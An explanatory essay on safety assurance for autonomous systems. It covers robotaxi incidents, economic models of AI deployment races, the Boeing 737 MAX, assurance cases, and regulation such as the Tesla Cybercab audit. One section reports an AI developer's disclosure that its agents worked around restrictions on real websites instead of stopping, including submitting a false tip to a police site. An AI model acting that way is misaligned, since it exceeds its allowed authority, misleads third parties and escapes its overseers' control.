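A proof that the backup always brings the car to a stop at the kerb could have been correct without covering this accident. To cover it, the model would have had to include a person under the car, which an engineer might understandably leave out. A cruder runtime rule would have worked better, requiring the car to stay still after any contact with a person until a human has checked. The car would only need to detect that it had touched someone, not where that person is now. More robotaxis would then block the road after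 harmless bumps.

California's regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the accident, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024. Crash statistics also depend on companies' own reports. Jang compared the operators' descriptions with the recorded points of contact in 26 crashes where the driverless car had struck the other party. A language model that read only the descriptions identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in seven of the crashes. A company can describe a crash accurately and still make the other driver sound like the cause.

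### School buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, the Austin school district counted 19 times that Waymo cars had driven past its stopped buses. Some of these incidents happened after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. NHTSA opened an investigation, and in December Waymo issued a recall, which for a robotaxi means a software update.

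Because the cars didn't hit any children, the fault doesn't appear in the crash statistics for those months, however carefully anyone builds the benchmark.

This looks like the easiest of the cases to catch in advance, because the law supplies the specification and the test needs only a bus, flashing lights and an approaching car. But the tests described earlier showed that an autopilot can pass a hard case and fail an easier one, so one successful stop wouldn't prove much. The test would have to vary the side of the road, the number of lanes, the sunlight and when the lights start to flash. A runtime rule against passing a stopped bus would help only if the car detected the lights. Cummings suspects that a faulty update introduced the problem. If so, running a fixed set of bus tests on each new version would have been the cheapest protection.

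### Tesla's driving software

Most Teslas on the road are at Level 2, so their drivers are supposed to supervise. When NHTSA closed its first large investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it had identified 467 crashes, at least 13 of them fatal. The agency criticised the gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Level 2 relies on drivers to keep watching a system that rarely requires intervention. That assumption failed, as experiments on human supervision had suggested it would since the 1990s.

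The newer investigations concern the more capable software that Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving. One covers crashes in fog, sun glare and other conditions that reduce visibility, according to the Associated Press' *Feds open probe into Tesla cybercabs a day after launch in Texas* (2026). (The article is mainly about a separate audit of whether Tesla's new taxis meet federal equipment rules.) These investigations are still open, and NHTSA may conclude that the software was not to blame.

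If the software did drive too fast for what its cameras could see, the relevant runtime check is a simple speed limit based on visibility. A car that can see 40 metres ahead, reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared must not go faster than about 17.7 metres per second, or 64 kilometres per hour. An engineer could prove that this rule prevents collisions with stationary objects. But the car has to measure how far it can see, and a camera blinded by the sun may produce a picture that looks like an empty road. A different kind of sensor could provide a cross-check. Without one, the proof relies on the network to detect when its cameras can't see properly, so engineers would have to test that ability in real fog and glare.

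### Software agents on real websites

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In one case, reported by Fortune, a model submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders.

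Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but these agents had more authority than their tasks needed. The evaluators had assumed that an agent would stay within its task or stop when something blocked it. No proof about the model was available. A gate outside the model that allowed access only to listed sites would have stopped most such actions regardless of the model's output, just as the list of approved accounts stops a payment to a stranger. Anthropic also restricted the agents from outside the model when it responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

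Nobody detected and reported the false tip for about two months. A car crash leaves dents, witnesses and sensor recordings, whereas a web form submitted by an agent looks much like one submitted by a person. Agents also have no agreed unit of exposure comparable to miles driven, and no equivalent of police crash records to compare with. For now, the evidence about agents in use therefore consists almost entirely of single cases, most of which the agents' makers found and chose to disclose.

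### How a good rate can hide a fault

Suppose Waymo's software had an extra fault that injured someone once every 10 million miles. Over 271 million miles, the fault would add 27 injury crashes, and the reduction in such crashes compared with human drivers would fall from 82% to about 79%. Nobody could distinguish that change from chance using the rate alone, but an investigator who examined three or four of the crashes might well see the pattern.

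Cruise's experience shows that a system can have a good crash record despite a dangerous flaw. In September 2023, the company reported that its cars had crashed 65% less often than human ride-hailing drivers over their first million driverless miles. That figure may well have been accurate, because the cars' instruction to pull over after a side impact caused no disaster until one of them pulled over with a person trapped underneath.

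A single accident is just as poor a guide to the crash rate. At one fatal crash per 45 million miles, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has about a 6% chance of a fatal crash in its first 3 million miles. If ten companies each ran such a fleet, the chance that at least one would have a fatal crash is nearly even. The public would probably blame that company's technology, without statistical grounds for doing so.

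An investigation is valuable because every car in a fleet runs the same software. If a robotaxi misjudges a school bus, every other car with that software may do the same, whereas a person's mistake is evidence about only one driver. Investigators can therefore justify a recall after one event without knowing how often the error occurs.

Koopman expects people to judge robotaxis incident by incident for years, because society will demand it and because the net effect on safety is not yet known. The objection is that stopping a service over one fault can do more harm than the fault itself. On Waymo's figures, each million miles returned to human drivers would add about three injury crashes, or between one and two with the lower benchmark for San Francisco. At 50 million miles a quarter, suspending the whole fleet for three months would add roughly 80 to 155 injury crashes, if human drivers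 made all the same trips.

A narrower and much less disruptive restriction would keep a company's cars away from the conditions in which the fault appears until the company has shown that the repair works. The Austin school district asked Waymo to adopt such a restriction by staying off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but Waymo declined.

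## Economic pressure to deploy before assurance is complete

A parked robotaxi earns nothing, so its owner loses money by waiting for repairs or more evidence. In *The infrastructure of life part 1* (Robohub, 2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield argued that making autonomous systems safe would mean slowing their development, while commercial and political pressure pushed governments to be more permissive. The pressure to deploy early has several causes, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

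### What a company gains by not waiting

Companies get much of the financial return from autonomy only when they remove the human operator. Suppose a company tests 1,000 robotaxis for 16 hours a day, each with a safety driver who costs £20 an hour. The drivers cost £320,000 a day, or almost £10 million a month. Making the cars safer doesn't reduce this cost until the company also removes the drivers.

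Companies can overestimate the savings. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 its chief executive conceded that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people again. A rare but serious fault can stay hidden much longer than bad answers, which customers notice quickly.

Releasing first can also win customers whom later rivals find hard to attract. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons. Users' corrections improve a product, which attracts more users. AI companies can use their best models to build the next ones. Personal agents learn their users' habits, so anyone who switches has to start again. Contributors to Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, argue instead that rivals copy AI knowledge quickly and that AI products show few of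 the network effects that would protect a first mover.

Some evidence becomes available only after release. Choi and colleagues model a company that can release a product now and learn at once whether it is safe, or test it privately for a period first. Suppose a safe product earns 100 in each of two periods, and an unsafe one costs the company 300 in damages before it is withdrawn. If private tests catch every unsafe product, the company releases early only when the chance that the product is unsafe is below 25%. At 25%, the expected profit from the extra period and the expected damages are both 75. If private tests catch nothing, the company releases early whenever that chance is below 40%. Better private tests therefore reduce the pressure to release a product before its safety is known.

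Rivals also share the benefits of assurance. Suppose a library of test scenarios costs 10 to build and is worth 4 to each of five companies. It would be worth 20 to the industry, but no company would pay for it alone. This sharing can lead companies to deploy hastily, but it can also delay deployment, because a company may wait for a rival to find out in public whether the technology is safe.

### Who pays for the harm

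A pedestrian bears some of the risk of a robotaxi without receiving any of the fares. The law can make the company pay damages, but courts can't collect more than the company owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose a company can release a product now and earn 100, with a 10% chance of causing harm worth 2,000. If it waits for more tests, it earns 50, with a 1% chance of the same harm. Its assets can cover at most 300 in damages.

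| | Release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 100 | 50 |
| Expected harm | 200 | 20 |
| Expected damages the company pays | 30 | 3 |
| Value to the company | 70 | 47 |
| Value to society | −100 | 30 |

The company releases now, although society would be better off if it waited. Under full liability of 2,000, releasing now would be worth −100 to the company and waiting would be worth 30, so it would wait. Any liability above about 556 would be enough to make it wait, because the extra expected damages from releasing now would exceed the extra 50 in earnings.

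Full liability still fails if the company misjudges the risk. Managers who believe the chance of harm is 1% if they release now and 0.1% if they wait will value releasing now at 80 and waiting at 48.

### When a rival might go first

Competition can lead companies to release products early even when they would prefer that everyone waited. In a simplified version of Choi and colleagues' model, two companies face the same profits and damages as in the testing example. Their technology is so similar that their products are either both safe or both dangerous, with a 30% chance that they are dangerous. A period of private testing would show which is true.

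Early release brings an expected profit of 70 in the first period and expected damages of 90, so it loses 20. But suppose a company that releases alone keeps 90% of the market afterwards. These are the expected values for one company:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 35 | 7 |
| Company releases early | 43 | 25 |

Each company does better by releasing early whatever the other does, yet both end up with 25 instead of 35. If the early company kept only 60% of the market, both would wait. At 70%, each would release early only if it expected the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out. The dispute about network effects matters because a small first-mover advantage may not start a race.

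### Does it help to know how rivals are doing?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a more extreme race, to build the first transformative AI. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is equally bad for every team. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while for a team with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

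Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. More rivals and more enmity both reduce safety. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas in the report give these chances of disaster:

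| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities usually raises the risk, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. Public information can still be safer than private information when μ, the importance of capability relative to corner-cutting, and e, the enmity between teams, are both low. Adding teams can also lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

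Later models give more reasons to favour openness. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, but *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. In this model, states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety when they learn they are close. Public information is safer than private information unless small leads largely decide the race.

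Teams in the 2013 model also choose only once, so they can't respond to one another. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can watch each other and stop. When the risk of disaster is high enough relative to the profit from continuing, each wants to stop if the other does. If each company immediately sees when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes. Finding out faster can also backfire if the companies only partly trust each other, because each may wait for proof that its rival has stopped.

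In a companion model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can slow down and speed up again. High risk can then make restraint self-enforcing, but restraint is weaker when capabilities are hidden, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

These results are compatible. Information is dangerous when companies can use it only to judge how hard they must race, but it helps when they can use it to reward one another's restraint. Robotaxi companies seem closer to the dangerous case, because they can see a rival's launch at once but rarely see its internal safety evidence.

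### More rivals, and one that slows down

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) agree with the 2013 model that more competitors usually mean more danger. Above a critical number of competitors, companies race even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. According to a UChicago News summary of the work, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, one company's credible promise to go slowly should make the others slow down too.

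Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about promises. With three evenly matched labs, rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint only if the prize for winning is more than three times the value each lab keeps anyway. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

In Gan's model, three racing labs get through a critical period of AI development in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while a common speed rule stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs taken from a scenario, so the figures illustrate the gap rather than forecast it. Raising every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the risk only to 54%, partly because the labs race faster in response. For the same reason, Gan expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.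 The accord, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

The effect of adding labs is less certain when each new lab adds its own danger instead of sharing a fixed total. Each lab may then put less effort into speed as more labs join, although the total risk still rises in Gan's examples. If all labs published their findings immediately, none could get ahead and they would slow to the speed of the common rule, but real releases are late and incomplete.

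People don't follow these models closely. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played an AI race game in pairs. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 but raised that player's risk of a setback. Changing the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction. In exploratory analyses, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their rival did, and tended to choose it more when they were behind.

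That last pattern differs from a result for states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022). In that paper's model, a state that is behind does not use a risky technology until it catches up, provided the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable. The experiment's players risked only their own winnings, so neither result applies directly to a company that endangers other people.

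In the catastrophe models, a disaster ruins every competitor, which gives them all a reason to stop. Robotaxis differ because a crash mostly harms people on the road, so the company has less reason for restraint unless the law or its customers provide one.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, a software system on the Boeing 737 MAX, had no learned parts. It had authority to move the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail that tips the nose up or down, without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle of the oncoming air, but MCAS acted on only one.

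The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes what followed. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight. The aircraft survived because an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. The captain didn't mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the crew who flew the aircraft the next day lacked that information. On their flight, the same fault caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times, and all 189 people on board died. Less than five months later, the same type of failure killed 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight.

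The committee's investigators named production pressure among the causes. Boeing felt strong pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo, so it cut costs and held to its production schedule, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Boeing also had a financial incentive to avoid requiring simulator training for pilots, because its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the new model required it.

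The report is good evidence that the pressure existed, but weaker evidence that it caused the flaw. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it. Airbus faced the same competition, and the staff also blamed faulty technical assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and poor FAA oversight.

Limited liability explains Boeing's decision to use one sensor poorly. The crashes led to the grounding of its best-selling jet and billions of dollars in losses (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*). By January 2020, Boeing put the cost at more than $18 billion, far more than it could have saved by using one sensor. The company seems to have underestimated the danger, partly by assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault. Higher damages do little to deter a company that thinks an accident is very unlikely, and a tight schedule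 gives its staff less time to discover that they are wrong.

### Driverless cars and AI agents

The clearest public record of schedule pressure at a driverless-car company concerns Uber. Days after its test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018, the New York Times reported that Uber wanted to start a driverless service by the end of the year. Its cars in Arizona were struggling to meet a target of 13 miles between human interventions. Uber had also cut the staff in each car from two to one, which saved labour but left nobody to notice when the remaining supervisor looked away. The NTSB blamed the supervisor's inattention and Uber's inadequate safety culture, but did not establish that the deadline caused the crash.

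Other companies did not launch by the dates they announced. General Motors told investors in 2017 that it would launch robotaxis at scale in 2019, then postponed the launch to do more testing. Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but its service began only in June 2025, with a few cars and an employee in each. An announced date is therefore weak evidence that a company will release a car too soon.

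AI agents are cheaper to release because they need no vehicles and often no permit. In McKinsey's 2025 survey on AI, 23% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up an agent somewhere in the business, and another 39% said they were experimenting with one. Sifakis attributes the enthusiasm for multi-agent systems to marketing and strategy at least as much as to technical maturity. Large technology companies have published protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, but these don't make the resulting behaviour reliable.

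The 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, covered 30 prominent agents and found agent-specific safety documents for only four. Companies may test more than they publish, but without public evidence, customers usually can't tell which agent is safer.

The heads of AI companies describe the pressure themselves. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, quotes two of them from January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements may be sincere and also serve the companies' interests. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that common rules would relieve companies of the pressure to match their rivals, and other critics warn that rules could protect established companies from new ones.

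### What makes companies wait

A serious accident can end a business. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and General Motors closed Cruise about a year after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian, having spent more than $10 billion on it. This threat should restrain a company with a valuable brand and plenty of money more than a start-up that will run out of cash next year, because the start-up has much less to lose.

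Insurance could solve the problem of limited assets. If the law made the company in the earlier example insure against the full harm of 2,000, a fair premium would be 200 for releasing now and 20 for waiting. The company would then wait, as it would under full liability. But if the insurer can't tell whether the company has done the tests and charges 40 either way, releasing now is worth 60 and waiting only 10. Compulsory insurance therefore improves safety only if insurers can judge the assurance work.

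Insurers are only beginning to price these risks. In January 2026, the US insurer Lemonade launched a policy that uses Tesla's vehicle data to charge about half the usual rate per mile when Full Self-Driving is engaged. Other insurers, including Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies, the Financial Times reported in November 2025. An exclusion leaves the loss with the business that uses an AI agent. This encourages caution if the business can pay, but leaves victims without compensation if it can't.

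Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 gives insurers a stronger reason to investigate which automated cars are dangerous and why. When an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victims first and can then claim the money back from the maker or anyone else at fault.

Some carmakers have voluntarily accepted liability. Volvo announced in 2015 that it would take full responsibility whenever its cars were driving themselves. Mercedes-Benz made a similar commitment for Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that at first worked only in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. Such a promise is some evidence of confidence, because it would be expensive for a company that expected many crashes. But it is much easier to make for slow motorway traffic than for a whole city.

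A maker of Level 2 systems can instead argue that the driver was responsible, but this defence does not always succeed. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

Customers can also demand safety, but CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, argues that how much they demand depends partly on how AI companies make money. A bank that buys an agent to move its own funds will probably ask for more evidence of safety than someone who uses a free shopping assistant.

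### When waiting is the mistake

Assurance also does harm when it delays a safer product that would save lives. The lives-saved argument for releasing driverless cars early relies on this. The liability example left out this harm because it counted only the company's earnings as a benefit.

Choi and colleagues include the customers. For a company without competitors, they show that private and social incentives match when its liability is

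L = D / (1 + C)

where D is the total harm and C is what customers gain for each unit of the company's profit. Suppose customers gain four times as much as the company earns. Releasing now is then worth 500 − 200 = 300 to society, and waiting is worth 250 − 20 = 230. Society would prefer an early release, but full liability would make the company wait. Liability of 400 would lead it to release now.

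This is a real argument against making companies pay for all the harm they cause while customers keep most of the benefit. Limiting what companies pay, however, would leave victims with 400 for harm worth 2,000 unless someone else paid the rest. The argument also depends heavily on the estimate of risk. If the chance of harm from releasing now were 14% instead of 10%, early release would be worth only 220 to society, and waiting would be better. A company that wants to release early for its customers' sake therefore needs evidence good enough to tell a 10% risk from a 14% one.

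## What regulators and standards require before approval

A company that wants to release an autonomous system has to persuade someone that the risk is acceptable. A single proof, test or crash record is rarely enough, so engineers combine the evidence into a structured argument called an assurance case. Some regulators insist on seeing it before anyone uses the system, but in the United States a carmaker can start a driverless service without showing an assurance case to any federal official.

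### A small assurance case

Britain made assurance cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Operators had to explain why their platforms were safe, not just follow a list of rules.

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle on a private site, in daylight and on dry roads, at up to 10 metres per second. The shuttle subtracts 3 metres from every gap it measures. This is a case for one hazard, hitting a stationary obstacle:

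| Part | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The shuttle hits the obstacle in fewer than 1 in 500 approaches | The sub-claims below |
| Sub-claim 1 | It stops in time if it overstates the gap by at most 3 metres and brakes at 5 metres per second squared or more | A computer-checked proof |
| Sub-claim 2 | It overstates the gap by more than 3 metres in fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches | 3,000 test approaches with no larger error |
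| Sub-claim 3 | It brakes more weakly than that in fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches | 3,000 brake tests with no weaker result |
| Open doubt | No test obstacle was a chain or a closed gate | None yet |

By sub-claim 1, a collision requires a large gap error or weak brakes, so its probability is at most 1/1,000 + 1/1,000, or 1 in 500. Each test result has 95% confidence, so we can be at least 90% confident that both bounds hold.

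The claim is still weak, because a shuttle that meets 20 obstacles a day could hit one every 25 days without contradicting it. To claim 1 in 50,000, the company would need 100 times as many tests of each kind. It could collect some of them in service, with an attendant on board and a log of every gap error.

Specialists call the open doubt a defeater, because it could defeat the argument even if all the evidence is correct. This one is realistic, since Waymo recalled about 1,200 robotaxis in 2025 after some had hit chains, gates and similar barriers. The engineers could test the shuttle with chains, remove the chains from the site or exclude them from the claim.

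They could also make the case look stronger by leaving out the last row. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. The aircraft had an assurance case, which Charles Haddon-Cave's official review called "a lamentable job from start to finish". Its writers had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe, and set out to document that. An assurance case therefore needs a reviewer who looks for doubts and has no stake in the outcome.

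### Who has to convince whom

| Field | Who judges before use | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, Europe and US | The aviation authority | A design that meets the safety rules, and a disciplined development process |
| Eye-test device, US | The Food and Drug Administration | Results such as those of the trial described earlier |
| Cars under UN regulations | A national approval authority | Passed tests and audited documents |
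| Cars in Britain, under a new law | The government | Safe and legal driving without human monitoring |
| Cars in the US | The maker | Compliance with standards for equipment and crash protection |
| High-risk AI in the EU | Usually the maker | Risk management, accuracy and human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons, US | Senior defence officials | Realistic tests and appropriate human judgement |

### Aviation: proofs as one item among many

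The European regulator, EASA, published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance grades applications by how much authority the machine has. At Level 1 the machine assists a person, at Level 2 the two work as a team, and at Level 3 the machine acts largely by itself. The 2024 issue covers only Levels 1 and 2. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

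EASA addresses the broken links between requirements and code with "learning assurance". Engineers write requirements for the training data as well as for the network, and show that the data cover the operational design domain. They must then show that the network performs well on new data and that small changes in its input don't cause large changes in its output.

A verifier can help with the last step, and EASA accepts formal methods as one way to do it. A 2023 study by EASA and Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a network that predicts how long a mechanical bearing will last. But a proof of stability can't show that the training data were representative, so it doesn't replace the rest of the process.

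Since 2011, aviation standards have allowed proofs to replace some tests of conventional software. The method must be sound, and engineers must qualify any tool whose output they rely on without checking. Many of today's network verifiers would struggle to qualify, judging by their errors in the 2026 competition, but a small proof checker might qualify.

In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, began work on a joint standard for machine learning. The standard, SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324, was still a draft in late 2025 and covers networks that don't change once in service. Like EASA's guidance, it sets out a development process in which a proof can support verification but isn't enough for approval on its own.

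### Cars: an argument, a formula and a careful driver

UL 4600, a voluntary US standard written mainly by Koopman and first published in 2020, requires an assurance case and lists hazards that the case must address. Makers must also get an independent assessment and, once the vehicle is in service, track measurements that could prove a claim wrong. For the shuttle, one such measurement would be the number of gap errors above 3 metres. The standard sets no pass mark, which suits a technology without an accepted test but means that two cars with very different crash rates could both comply.

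ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the AI components of a car. It builds on two older standards, one for malfunctions and one for systems that work as designed but not well enough. A network that misses a grey lorry usually falls under the second, because nothing in it has broken. "PAS" means the document is provisional, and ISO must turn it into a full standard or withdraw it within six years.

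Neither document is an approval. Many countries outside the United States require one before sale, often under United Nations regulations. UN Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping on motorways, contains an unusually exact specification. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 metres per second squared is just enough, and 0.35 seconds allows for a delay. If the difference is 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. The other vehicle must also have been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds.

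Engineers could prove this property for a model of the car, using the methods described for closed loops. There is no comparable formula for a city junction. In January 2026, a working party approved a broader UN text and sent it on for adoption. This text relies more on argument, combining an assurance case with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and monitoring in service.

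Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires its safety principles to aim for cars that drive at least as safely as "careful and competent human drivers". The government planned to have the full regulatory system working in the second half of 2027.

The British test's benchmark, a careful and competent driver, is stricter than the average driver. Suppose such drivers have half the average rate of injury crashes. Waymo's 82% reduction against its own benchmark would then fall to 64%, and the 71% reduction calculated with the lower San Francisco rate would fall to 42%. The British test is attractive in principle, but someone still has to put a number on it. The half used here is a guess, because police records don't identify careful drivers.

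### Human oversight in EU law and US weapons policy

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Makers must also help supervisors stay aware that they may rely on the system too much. Judging by the trial with radiologists, awareness alone does little to prevent overreliance, so a company that took the duty seriously would also test its supervisors with planted errors.

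The duty was to take effect on August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most makers of listed systems will assess their own compliance, so Europe also relies on a form of self-certification here. The duty does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own approval laws, and the Act excludes military systems.

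Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again after realistic tests, before the weapons are used. Some defensive systems under human supervision are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

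The word "appropriate" allows control through design and rules of use, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account does. The directive requires more evidence in advance than US car rules do, but the department that wants the weapon also judges the evidence.

### The Cybercab

NHTSA writes the US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which cover areas such as brakes, mirrors and crash protection. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency checks afterwards.

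On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial rides in Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the car met all applicable standards. NHTSA opened an audit the same day and announced it on September 4. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 cars, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the file that opened it. The agency is examining the data behind the certification and how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply.

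A week later, NHTSA sent Tesla a special order with 21 requests. Tesla had to answer them under oath and faced penalties of up to $139 million if it did not answer fully and truthfully (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026) describes the most awkward requests. In one group, NHTSA asks whether Tesla attached temporary controls to certify the cars. If it did, removing them might break a ban on disabling required safety equipment. In another, NHTSA demands any evidence that the cars fail a standard, even from tests that Tesla considers invalid.

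The hardest request concerns the brake standard, which requires that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." The order to Tesla states that no maker can certify that a car without a foot-operated brake complies with this requirement. Lambert expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers don't apply to a car without a human driver. NHTSA partly accepted similar reasoning in 2016, when it told Google that software could count as the "driver" under some standards. But it did not accept that a car without a pedal could meet the foot-control rule.

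Tesla had until September 30 to answer NHTSA and asked for eight more weeks. The agency extended the deadline to October 30, by which time the cars had been carrying passengers for eight weeks. Tesla responded, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version is one sentence declaring the whole file confidential. By mid-November, NHTSA had not announced a finding.

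Tesla carried on with its plans, and its vice president of engineering said on October 21 that the company was trying to deliver Cybercabs to private customers by the end of the year (Hogan, *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*). In November, it invited selected customers to order one for $29,990, plus $3,600 a year for the autonomous features (Cabral, 2026, *Tesla invites select customers to order their own driverless Cybercab*).

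### The company that asked first

Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, also makes a car without manual controls. It applied for an exemption from the standards and received one in July 2026. *Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls* (Roy, 2026) reports that the exemption allows up to 2,500 cars in each of the next two years, bars sales to the public, and requires extra reports on crashes and inappropriate stops. NHTSA can adjust these conditions as it sees how the cars behave.

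*Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) contrasts Zoox, which asked for an exemption, with Tesla, which didn't. But Zoox had also certified its own car, in 2022, and NHTSA investigated that too. NHTSA closed the investigation in 2025, when it gave Zoox a narrower exemption for demonstrations and required it to withdraw its statements that the car met the standards.

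When NHTSA considers an exemption, it compares the vehicle's performance, such as its stopping distance, with that of a compliant vehicle, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). The exemption therefore did not establish that Zoox's software drives well. The Cybercab audit is also about equipment. Tesla could win the argument about the pedal, or fit one to every car, without showing that its software recognises a stopped school bus.

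States can fill some of this gap. Texas requires companies to get authorisation before running driverless commercial services, but relies largely on their written statements that the vehicles meet the law's conditions.

### Should the maker be the judge?

Critics of self-certification object that it leaves the decision to the company that profits from approval. Outsiders also can't examine the company's reasoning, as the Cybercab shows. Tesla may have a good legal argument and good test data, but passengers can't tell. Its published statistics don't resolve the question either. A June 2026 letter to NHTSA, released by Senator Markey's office (2026), complained of "serious statistical problems" in them.

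Defenders can fairly reply that getting permission is slow. NHTSA took about 16 months to approve a small delivery vehicle from Nuro in 2020. General Motors applied in 2022 for a Cruise car without manual controls and abandoned the car in 2024 before the agency had decided. Zafar reports in *Tesla Shares Rise By 4% After NHTSA Letter* that the agency has since promised faster exemptions. The pedal rule also does little for safety in a car that nobody inside can drive.

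NHTSA has proposed dropping the pedal requirement for cars that only software can drive. It began work on eight sets of rule changes in a year, but the old standards stay in force until it finishes (Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026)). Zoox accepted a limit on its fleet and a ban on sales under its exemption, while Tesla self-certified and is taking orders. If the new rule arrives before the audit ends and Tesla faces no penalty, the next company will have little reason to apply for an exemption.

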